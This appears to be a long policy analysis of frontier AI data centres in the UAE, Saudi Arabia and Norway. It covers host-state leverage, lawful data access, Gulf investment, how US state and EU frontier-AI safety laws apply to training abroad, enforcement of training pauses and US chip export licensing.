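A host is more likely to use the milder measures, because it can present a delayed visa or a new charge as ordinary administration. Saudi Arabia already wants more state revenue from sources other than oil, including fees and penalties, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). The Responsible AI Policy it consulted on this year would also require companies to register AI systems and have them audited. Such rules have legitimate uses, but they also give officials more approvals to delay.

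A price rise can be large before it drives anyone away. Suppose an American company owns the chips at a site with 1 GW of computers. The chips and networks cost $26 billion, have four of their five years left, and would stand idle for six months if the company moved them:

- $26 billion ÷ 60 months × 6 months = $2.6 billion lost by moving
- 1 GW × a PUE of 1.25 × 8,760 hours × 4 years = 43.8 billion kWh
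- $2.6 billion ÷ 43.8 billion kWh = about 6 cents per kWh

The host could add almost 6 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour before it became cheaper for the company to leave. If the company had also paid for the building, which it can't move, it would accept a much larger increase. A long contract with a fixed price and arbitration in a neutral country gives some protection, though an arbitrator's award may come years after the power goes off.

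### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how host states gain bargaining power over foreign companies that build mines and oil fields. Before a company builds, it can still go elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes and other favours. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, and the host gradually learns how to run it. The host then asks for better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date.

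A host state can buy out the foreign companies that built an industry, as Saudi Arabia did with oil. American companies got their first concession there in 1933 and built up Aramco. The Saudi government bought them out in stages between 1973 and 1980.

A data centre fits Vernon's description less well because most of the money goes into chips, which age quickly. The next table shows what a host could seize at a site with 1 GW of computers. It is based on Epoch AI's costs, with chips and networks written off over five years and everything else over 20.

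| Years after opening | Chips and networks | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $26 billion | $12 billion | $38 billion |
| 1 | $20.8 billion | $11.4 billion | $32.2 billion |
| 3 | $10.4 billion | $10.2 billion | $20.6 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $9 billion | $9 billion |

After about five years, someone has to decide whether to spend another $26 billion on the site. The investor then regains much of its bargaining power, because a host that has behaved badly might not get the new chips. Newer chips also do far more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI projects that the Rubin chips at Narvik will do about 2.3 times as much per megawatt as the older chips in the first part of Stargate UAE. Still, old chips remain useful while new ones are scarce, so their value may fall more slowly than the table shows. An investor is most exposed in the first year or two after each delivery.

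The host's leverage also depends on who paid for the data centre. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips as well as the building, so Emirati money is tied up there and OpenAI can leave when its contract allows. Few other tenants could fill a gigawatt, so OpenAI might even negotiate a lower rent once G42 has built the site. Vernon's argument applies better where an American company invests its own money. AWS, for example, is due to open its first Saudi region in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

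### If either side cuts the other off

Gulf states have land, money and electricity, but they depend on American companies for new chips, many spare parts, software updates and the best models. The American government can also withhold chips by refusing export licences. An Emirati writer concedes this in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, and calls computing both his country's most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail.

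CSIS calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States needs the Gulf states in order to expand AI quickly, and they need American technology to diversify their economies. It doubts that anyone could embargo computing as oil has been embargoed, because computing depends on several inputs and no country controls them all.

| Action | First day | After six months | After three years |
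|---|---|---|---|
| Host cuts the power | Developer loses the site's capacity | Developer has replaced some of it; site owner has lost rent | Host has ageing chips and few willing tenants |
| Developer withdraws its models | Local users lose the service | Host runs other models on any chips it owns | Host depends on how good those models are |
| Suppliers stop new chips, parts and updates | Little changes | Security flaws and broken parts accumulate | Site has fallen well behind newer ones |

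The host can do harm faster, but the United States and its companies can do longer-lasting harm. Without replacement parts, a data centre would suffer less from failures than from falling behind other sites. If 5% of its chips failed each year, 86% would still work after three years, but other sites would by then have chips several times as efficient.

A power cut at Stargate UAE would also hurt the host's company, G42. The first 200 MW will cost about $127 million a month over five years, and if G42 owns the equipment, it would bear most of that cost while the power was off, unless OpenAI had to keep paying rent. A threat to cut the power is therefore most credible in a short crisis, when the host cares more about the next few days than about rent or later shipments.

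The Gulf states could also turn to China as a supplier. Its chips are less advanced, but CSIS notes that China doesn't tightly control their export and leads in open-source models. The Gulf states have kept some ties to Chinese technology companies. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that G42 removed Huawei chips from its data centres but transferred its shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to Lunate, another firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco has installed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres. These ties weaken the threat of an American cut-off, though neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia could get equally good chips from China today.

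### Orders for data and access

Lawful access powers let governments compel companies to hand over data or change how they operate. Brookings points out that even close allies' lawful access laws may conflict with American interests. The three host states differ mainly in who has to approve an order.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually approves a search or seizure | Prosecutors | Prosecutors, who answer to the king | A court, with exceptions for urgent cases |
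| Limits under data protection law | Federal law exempts government bodies and data held by security agencies | Public bodies can obtain data for security purposes | European rules, with narrower exceptions for security |
| Chance of challenging an order | Low where state security is involved | Low where state security is involved | Good, before independent judges |

Norwegian law also lets the country's foreign intelligence service collect cross-border communications in bulk. The service needs a court's approval, and a committee that parliament appoints oversees it. A site at Narvik would send most of its answers abroad, so the law could cover some of this traffic, though encryption would hide its contents.

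Saudi authorities could soon have more data within reach. National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* describes a draft rule under which companies "shall store Personal Data within the Kingdom". It is unclear whether companies could also keep a copy abroad. The consultation closed on 5 November 2026. The fines, at most $1.3 million for a first violation, are trivial for a large developer, but a company that wants to keep operating in the country would still have to comply.

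Abu Dhabi's national security adviser controls G42 and may not need a formal order to get its cooperation, so the text of the law may matter less than the people involved. But G42 can hand over only what it has. If OpenAI keeps the encryption keys in the United States and quickly deletes conversations from the site, an order to G42 would produce little readable data. An order to OpenAI's own local staff would be harder to resist, so they should not be able to unlock the data either.

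The United States can also demand data stored at foreign sites. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must answer a valid warrant for communications or customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. That includes conversations that OpenAI keeps in Abu Dhabi and files that Microsoft's customers keep at Narvik. Data held by G42 or Nscale is covered only if an American court has jurisdiction over the company. The Act doesn't give American agents the right to enter a building abroad or override the host's own powers.

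One country can order a company to hand over data that another country's law forbids it to release. European data protection rules, which Norway applies, don't recognise a foreign order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The US CLOUD Act allows agreements under which each side's authorities can send orders directly to the other's companies, and the United States has made them with Britain and Australia. A partner's laws must protect privacy and civil liberties well, a test that the UAE and Saudi Arabia would struggle to pass.

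### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Reed Smith, a law firm, traces the idea to a 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps data in Luxembourg. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that Monaco has a similar arrangement in Luxembourg and that G42 wants to offer the same service in its own data centres.

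Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further and open such arrangements to companies. Despite the name, the draft mentions AI only in its title, as O'Connell, in *KSA*, points out, and it covers data centre services in general. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub:

| Hub | User | Law that applies | What it requires |
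|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | Set by treaty, with immunity for staff, premises and data | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended | A foreign operator | The foreign country's | An agreement between the states, and a guarantee that the operator will obey the law |
| Virtual | A service provider's customers | The customer's home country's, for the customer's content | The provider designates that country |

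An American developer could benefit from a virtual hub without a treaty. The draft counts software and data as customer content, which would probably include the weights of a model that the developer ran on rented machines. American courts would then have exclusive jurisdiction over the weights.

The exceptions are broad, however. Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". A chatbot's answers about the royal family might be enough. The Saudi cabinet could also end any arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty. The law would then keep applying for at least 120 days so that customers could move out. They could easily copy a model's weights to another country in that time, but building a replacement data centre takes about two years.

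The draft would not bind other countries' courts either. If a French company kept its files in a virtual hub run by Amazon, Saudi Arabia would treat them as subject to French law, but an American court could still order Amazon to produce them under the CLOUD Act.

The Saudi hub law was probably still a draft in late 2026. The regulator's consultation closed in May 2025, and Semafor reported in January 2026 that the law was not yet in force. DGA Group's July 2026 list of nine new Saudi rules and proposals on AI, data and digital government did not include it. A developer should not rely on the law's protections until the government publishes a final text.

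### Leverage through money

Gulf states also have influence over AI developers through their investments, wherever the servers are. Observer, a news site, and Phenomenal World report these holdings:

| Investor | State behind it | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, through shares once owned by the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
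| Humain | Saudi Arabia | $3 billion in xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic and xAI |

A shareholder's contract may give it votes, a board seat, private information about the business or the right to buy more shares later. These investors' contracts are private, so little is known about their rights. FTX's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no votes. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a special trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, which limits what outside investors can do with their votes.

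The equity stakes also appear to be small. Humain supplied $3 billion of the $20 billion that xAI raised in January 2026. Assuming xAI was valued at $200 billion, that bought Humain 1.5% of the company. xAI merged with SpaceX the following month, so Humain would now hold a smaller share of a larger company.

American law discourages foreign investors from asking for more than shares. A government committee, CFIUS, can review even a small foreign investment in a sensitive technology company if the investment comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. A Gulf fund that mainly wants a good return has reason to accept shares without these rights.

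Informal influence is probably stronger. Vernon's reasoning also works against investors, because a fund can't take back money it has already paid. But a developer that needs more next year will try to keep the fund happy. Phenomenal World cites reports that Sam Altman has sought $50 billion or more from the Gulf's sovereign funds since early 2026. In a 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power and make their requests harder to refuse.

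Money can also reach the officials who decide policy. Phenomenal World, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that shortly before Trump's inauguration in 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. The purchase gives reviewers a reason to ask who besides the developer benefits from a deal, though it doesn't prove that the money affected the later chip agreements.

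Humain could become both a shareholder in xAI and its landlord. xAI plans to open a 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia, which would be its first outside the United States, and Phenomenal World expects it to train its own models in the country. Holding both roles would give Humain two ways to put pressure on xAI, although any harm it did to the company would also reduce the value of its own shares.

### The comparison with Taiwan

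Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the United States has a strong interest in its defence. Brookings calls this a "useful, if imperfect" analogy for AI data centres. If training sites that take years to replace were concentrated abroad, the United States might have to promise to defend those sites too. CSIS expects computing to tie Washington to the Gulf much more closely than current US strategy assumes.

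Soliman (2026) disagrees in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*. He argues that developers can copy their systems and move work between countries, so losing some Gulf sites would be nothing like losing an oil supply. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8–10 GW of AI capacity, spread over many sites and operators. Three days after he published this, Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centres. Many customers did move their work, but Amazon lost data stored only in the region. Soliman is right that weights are easy to copy, but moving the work also requires spare chips elsewhere, which are scarce.

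A more important difference is that Taiwan produces new chips, while the Gulf would only hold some of the existing ones. Losing Taiwan's factories would stop most growth in computing capacity everywhere. If the Gulf's sites went offline, capacity elsewhere would keep growing and eventually make up the loss.

The Gulf's current share is hard to measure because public figures often mix running sites with planned ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists the UAE at 6.4 GW, almost a third of the American total, although Stargate UAE had no computers running that year. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show where the chips are.

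Soliman cites a forecast that data centre capacity in the Gulf will triple to 3.3 GW by 2030, which implies about 1.1 GW now. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. These figures, and Epoch AI's forecast of about 100 GW for AI in 2030, give the following shares:

| Basis | Gulf | World | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres today | 1.1 GW | 55 GW | 2% |
| 2030, with the Gulf at its forecast capacity | 3.3 GW | 100 GW | 3.3% |
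| 2030, with all the planned AI sites built | 8–10 GW | 100 GW | 8–10% |

The first two rows probably overstate the share. The first compares the Gulf's capacity with the world's average use, and the second counts all the Gulf's ordinary data centres as if they were for AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* points to a similar result. It projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11% of AI computing by the end of the decade. The UAE and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5 GW of the nearly 24 GW in the large announcements it lists from these countries, and the same proportion of the 11% would be about 4% of the world total.

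A dependency becomes worrying when replacing the lost computing takes longer than a developer can afford. Suppose computing outside the Gulf grows by 50% a year:

| Share of computing lost | Time until growth elsewhere replaces it |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 months |
| 13% | 4 months |
| 33% | 12 months |

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in a little over four months, so an American developer could lose its lead after a setback of that length. By this test, the fear becomes reasonable at about 13% of the computing that American developers use. The threshold would be 6% if computing grew only 20% a year, and 31% if it tripled every year.

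Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030. If the Gulf added 3.3 GW for American developers, it would host about 6% of their computing. If the UAE built its whole 5 GW campus, Humain reached 3 GW, and American developers used all of it, the share would be about 14%. Sites in other countries would lower both figures. At 50% growth, the comparison with Taiwan is therefore exaggerated today, but would become reasonable if the Gulf states carried out their plans in full.

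A single developer could become dependent on a host state much sooner than the world as a whole. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing isn't used by frontier developers, so a site that is small by world standards can be large for its tenant. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that tripled to 5.7 GW and OpenAI then added the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, 15% of its computing would be there. Governments should therefore ask each developer how much of its computing is in each host state, since one company could pass the threshold for dependence while the Gulf's share of the world total stayed below 5%.

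## Whether training abroad escapes safety rules at home

A developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi puts its machines under Emirati law, but it may still be subject to American or European law. Three American states and the European Union now regulate the most powerful AI models, and none of their laws exempts a model because it was trained abroad. Officials would still find it harder to check or stop what happens at a foreign site.

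### What each law attaches to

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sets no condition on where the training happens or where the developer is based. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

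New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds but adds a territorial limit. The final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Illinois passed the third state law in July 2026, the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) defines developers much as California does, and requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois.

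The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the law to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but exempts research and development before that point. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose, and the strictest duties start above 10²⁵.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
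|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches to | Training a frontier model | Training one that has a link to New York | Training a frontier model; filing duty for work in Illinois | Placing a model on the EU market |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²³, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing in January 2027, audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
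| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from an earlier version of the bill by the Illinois General Assembly.

A large run in the Gulf would easily pass these thresholds. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, at the assumed speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 14 hours and 10²⁶ in just under six days. Dividing the work between countries wouldn't help a developer stay under them, because the state laws count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original run.

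None of the state laws expressly requires a developer to disclose where its data centres are. New York's disclosure statement must list the developer's offices in the state and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It could therefore reveal a large Gulf shareholder but not a Gulf data centre. The office in charge can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for a list of sites without a new law.

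### Three developers in Abu Dhabi

Suppose three developers, each with revenue above $500 million, train frontier models in Abu Dhabi. Alder remains based in San Francisco and sells its model in the United States and Europe. Birch sells in the same places but has moved its legal seat to Abu Dhabi. Cedar is based in Abu Dhabi, has no American staff or assets, and sells only in the Gulf and Asia.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
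|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework, incident reports, reports on internal use | Survives | Probably survives | No practical reach |
| California: whistleblower protection | Survives, though weaker for staff abroad | Clearest for staff still in California | No practical reach |
| New York: similar framework and reports | Survives once the model has a link to New York | The same | Doesn't apply |
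| Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | Survives | Probably survives | No practical reach |
| EU: risk assessment, security, incident reports | Survives for models on the EU market | The same | Doesn't apply unless the model reaches the EU |

Training abroad has freed Alder from almost none of the safety rules at home. California requires it to publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Alder must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This duty matters most at a training site because it can apply before the model is public. New York's law might start to apply later, if nobody in New York works on the model and Alder doesn't run it there before release.

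EU rules mostly apply once a model is sold there, but a provider must notify the Commission before then if the model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, within two weeks of that happening or of learning that it will. Providers of these models must also secure the "physical infrastructure", which for Alder would include the building in Abu Dhabi.

Moving abroad does little to free Birch from California's SB 53. According to JD Supra, California will probably apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with other laws. Having a new subsidiary do the training wouldn't get Birch below the revenue threshold either, because affiliates' revenue counts. But an American court needs jurisdiction over the company, and the case usually has to relate to what the company does in the court's state. Selling a released model there is a clear link, but Birch could more easily contest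 a demand for reports on an unreleased model that only its staff in Abu Dhabi use.

Cedar escapes the safety rules in practice. SB 53's definition seems to cover it because it has trained a frontier model, but California would struggle to sue a company with no customers, staff or property there. The EU could still reach Cedar if another company built Cedar's model into a product and sold it in Europe. Cedar would then remain responsible for the model unless it had explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Article 2 of the AI Act also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU, even when the provider is elsewhere.

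A state-owned developer might have a further defence. New York and Illinois define a "person" by listing companies and other bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". Humain, which belongs entirely to Saudi state bodies, could argue that it falls outside this definition even if it sold models in New York.

To escape the rules, Cedar has to give up the whole American and European market. That could make sense for a government, or for a company that wants a model for its own research, but not for a developer that depends on subscription revenue. A company that stayed in San Francisco and only stopped selling in Europe would no longer be subject to the AI Act, but would still have all its duties under Californian law.

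### What distance weakens

The state laws rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. They give officials no specific right to inspect a data centre and no power to order a developer to stop a training run, so officials have no such powers to lose when training moves abroad. But distance does weaken the ordinary powers that courts and police use to enforce the laws.

Even within the US, Californian officials can't simply search a data centre in Texas, but they can turn to federal agents or the Texan courts. In Abu Dhabi, any inspection or seizure would need the UAE's consent. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so even an order against OpenAI's property might not cover them.

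Records kept abroad are easier to obtain than machines. An American court could demand the training logs that a San Francisco company keeps abroad, as it could with customers' data, but perhaps could not demand visitor logs and camera footage that belong to Khazna.

Whistleblowers lose more when training moves abroad. California's SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

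California's special protection for whistleblowers covers only the developer's own employees who are responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents, so it wouldn't cover Khazna's guards and electricians. A safety researcher whom OpenAI sent to Abu Dhabi might be covered, but an American judge couldn't restore a cancelled residence permit or stop an Emirati prosecution for revealing secrets.

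Auditors' access to a data centre abroad would depend on the developer's contract with the building's operator. The Illinois General Assembly's Act gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises. An auditor checking how well a developer protects unreleased weights in Abu Dhabi would want to see the machine hall, and would need a visa to do so. The Act binds the developer but not the operator, so the developer would have to write the auditor's access into their contract.

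The laws also leave a gap in reporting theft. All three states require a developer to report unauthorised access to weights if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to tell any of them, whether the theft happened in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

A quick order to stop a run would be the hardest to enforce. If a court or a new law ordered an American developer to stop, its engineers could probably do so from San Francisco in minutes. If the company refused, officials in the United States could enter the building or have the power cut. Abroad, they would have to ask the host, and requests for legal help between countries often take months. At the speed assumed for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, even one month is a long time:

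- 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second × 86,400 seconds = about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day
- 1.7 × 10²⁵ × 30 days = about 5 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer could start and finish a run five times the state threshold before the host replied. European officials could do little to stop it either. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine it for refusing, but these powers don't prevent a provider from training a model that isn't yet on sale.

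### The evidence on motive

Developers give other reasons for going abroad. When OpenAI announced its Norwegian site, Sam Altman credited "clean, affordable energy, ideal climate, and great partners", as quoted by ITPro. Brookings lists permissive siting rules and large subsidies among the attractions of some host states. Siting rules, which govern matters such as land use and on-site turbines, apply to the building, so a developer does escape those at home by building abroad.

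OpenAI blamed regulation when it paused Stargate UK, but it was avoiding the rules of a host country, not those of its home country. The pause shows that regulation can affect where a developer builds, but it doesn't show that American safety laws have driven any developer to the Gulf.

A company that wanted to avoid safety rules would be unlikely to announce it, so these statements are weak evidence. The dates are slightly better evidence, because Trump announced the Gulf agreements in May 2025, four months before California's governor signed SB 53. However, developers already had reason to expect regulation, because California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although the governor vetoed it.

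The small size of the penalties is the best evidence that present laws aren't driving developers abroad. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE costs about $127 million a month over five years, or $176,000 an hour. California's maximum penalty for one violation would cover less than six hours of that cost. A developer might commit several violations and would also get bad publicity, but it would hardly choose a country to avoid fines of this size.

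Research on polluting industries suggests how AI companies might respond to stricter safety rules. Economists have long tested whether firms move production to "pollution havens", countries with weak environmental rules. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports increased most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and estimated that Clean Air Act amendments led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries.

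Rules can therefore push some production abroad without causing a mass departure. But the comparison with AI is loose. A factory that moves to Mexico escapes American air-pollution rules, while a developer that trains in Abu Dhabi is still subject to SB 53, so AI developers have less to gain from moving. On the other hand, sending a trained model home costs almost nothing, which makes moving more attractive. These studies also measured the effects of rules that made production more expensive, so they can't be used to predict how developers would respond to a rule that banned a training run altogether.

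### Two views of what a developer could gain

On one view, a developer has almost nothing to gain by training abroad. The law applies to the company wherever it trains, and American courts can still reach its researchers, directors and bank accounts. Lying about a run in Abu Dhabi would break the same law as lying about one in Texas, and people at headquarters would probably know about it. The company would also risk its reputation, and perhaps its supply of chips, to avoid publishing a framework and sending quarterly reports. The only reliable way to escape the rules is to become like Cedar, which would lose a commercial developer far more in sales than it saved on paperwork.

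On the opposite view, a developer gains from training abroad because safety laws are harder to enforce there. These laws rely on the developer's own account of its risks, and the developer has to be honest only if an employee, an auditor or a court might contradict it. All three are less likely to do so at a foreign site. Even without planning a crime, the developer could put off assessing a worrying result or define internal use narrowly, because nobody is likely to visit. The host country may also want the training run to finish, for the rent and prestige, and might forbid the developer to release records. A data embassy that put the records under the home state's law would make such a ban less likely to work, if the host respected the arrangement.

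The first view is more convincing under today's laws. They mostly require documents that staff can write at headquarters, and a developer willing to ignore California's fines could do so without training abroad. The second view is more convincing for rules that have to be checked at the data centre, such as a limit on the size of training runs. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one, the answer would depend on the kind of rule it chose.

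### If a government paused or licensed training

None of the four laws requires government approval to train a model. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois come closest, but they are filings rather than licences. A developer that doesn't file in New York faces a penalty of only $1,000 a day, plus its share of the office's costs.

A compulsory pause would give a developer a much stronger reason to move training abroad. On the earlier assumptions, a 1 GW cluster loses $500 million of its value for each month it sits idle, or $3 billion over six months. The developer could reduce this loss by using the chips to serve customers, but it would still fear that a rival would keep training abroad.

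A developer that already had a foreign site could also move quickly. Suppose a pause stopped a run of 10²⁷ operations in Texas at the halfway point, and the developer copied a full 10 TB backup to Abu Dhabi over a connection of 100 gigabits a second:

- 80 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- 5 × 10²⁶ remaining operations ÷ 2 × 10²⁰ a second = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

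Even the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could finish the training run within a month if OpenAI used all the chips there for it. A developer without such a site would have to rent one or spend about two years building it. A company that built a data centre abroad purely for power could therefore use it to keep training during a later pause at home, so the company's original motive is a poor guide to this risk.

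How much a pause would push training abroad depends on what it covered:

| What an American pause covers | Who could still train in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|
| Training in the United States | Everyone, including American developers |
| American companies and their affiliates, anywhere | Foreign developers, including any that had given up their American seat and owners |
| Models on sale in the United States | Developers that sell elsewhere or use their models only internally |
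| American-designed chips, anywhere | Developers with other chips, or with chips that nobody checks |

A pause that covered only American territory would be the easiest to write, but also the easiest to avoid. A pause that covered companies, sales and chips together would leave few loopholes, but it would need inspections abroad and cause disputes with host states.

A licensing rule would give the government more bargaining power, because developers would want to keep their licences. The government could require each applicant to list all its sites worldwide and admit inspectors to them. Slow decisions would weaken this advantage. If a licence for a 1 GW training run took six months and a foreign site could start at once, waiting for the licence would delay the developer as much as a six-month pause. Developers would have much less reason to move abroad if they could count on a decision within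 a few weeks.

### Counting foreign sites

An international pause would need a count of every site large enough to be used to break it, and a count could miss all or part of Stargate UAE. The site is in the UAE, G42 probably owns its chips, and OpenAI is due to use them. If each country declared only the sites on its own territory and the UAE hadn't joined the pause, nobody would declare Stargate UAE. If each country instead declared only the computing its own companies use, the United States would declare OpenAI's share but not an Emirati tenant's.

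Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 cover nuclear material on a member's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. An agreement on training could count chips in the same way, using serial numbers to avoid counting any chip twice. Chipmakers' sales records would give inspectors an independent total to compare with what members declare.

Counting chips would not show what they were doing, and a small part of a large site would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE used nine-tenths of its chips to serve customers and the rest for a secret run:

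- 10% of 2 × 10²⁰ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁹ = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

During a training run, satellite images would show nothing unusual, and the site's electricity use might barely change. Inspectors would need to see which servers were exchanging large amounts of data, or read activity records that neither the operator nor the tenant could alter. They would also have to account for well over 90% of the chips and return often enough to catch a run lasting only two months.

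The host country would have to admit inspectors each time. Conditions on chip exports could secure the UAE's consent while it still needed more chips. Once a pause had begun, every developer looking for somewhere to train would be a possible customer, and the UAE would have to turn that business away if it let inspectors in.

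## Export licences and the conditions attached to them

The United States can set terms for a foreign data centre because it controls exports of the chips. A company that needs an export licence has to accept the conditions that come with it. But since July 2026, most of the companies behind Stargate UAE have not needed one. Humain still needs licences for its Saudi sites. Licences are not normally needed for sites in Norway.

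### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and related software. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a company may need a licence to move it from one foreign country to another or to transfer it to someone else in the same country.

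The process usually has four steps:

1. The seller applies to BIS, naming the chips, the buyer, the final users and the purpose.
2. BIS reviews the application with other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy.
3. BIS refuses, or approves a given number of chips, often with conditions.
4. The buyer accepts the conditions and needs new permission to resell the chips or put them to a use that the licence doesn't allow.

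Export licence conditions can apply to the data centre building as well as the chips. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that the licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricted entry by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations.

Export licences can take months and often arrive late, according to the Hindustan Times article *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. A two-month delay would cancel the UAE's estimated lead over American sites in how quickly a data centre can get power.

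### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Norway and 17 other close allies could buy chips almost without limit. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. The middle tier included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Portugal. Each country in it could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, which by Epoch AI's ratios would use only about 60 MW of power. Large cloud companies could apply for more if they kept most of their chips in the United States and allied countries.

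The rule also covered model weights, so a developer could have needed permission to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

On 12 May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The repeal ended the rule's control on model weights as well as its country tiers. Humain therefore needs a licence to receive a chip, but the diffusion rule no longer restricts developers from running their best models on that chip.

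### Where chips need a licence now

A rule issued in July 2026 eased exports to the UAE. Another, issued in November, restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and extended them to five more destinations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Norway, Britain, Portugal | Not normally |
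| UAE, approved companies | No |
| UAE, everyone else | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, but American companies are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly |
| Any country, if the site will provide substantial computing to a Chinese company | Yes |

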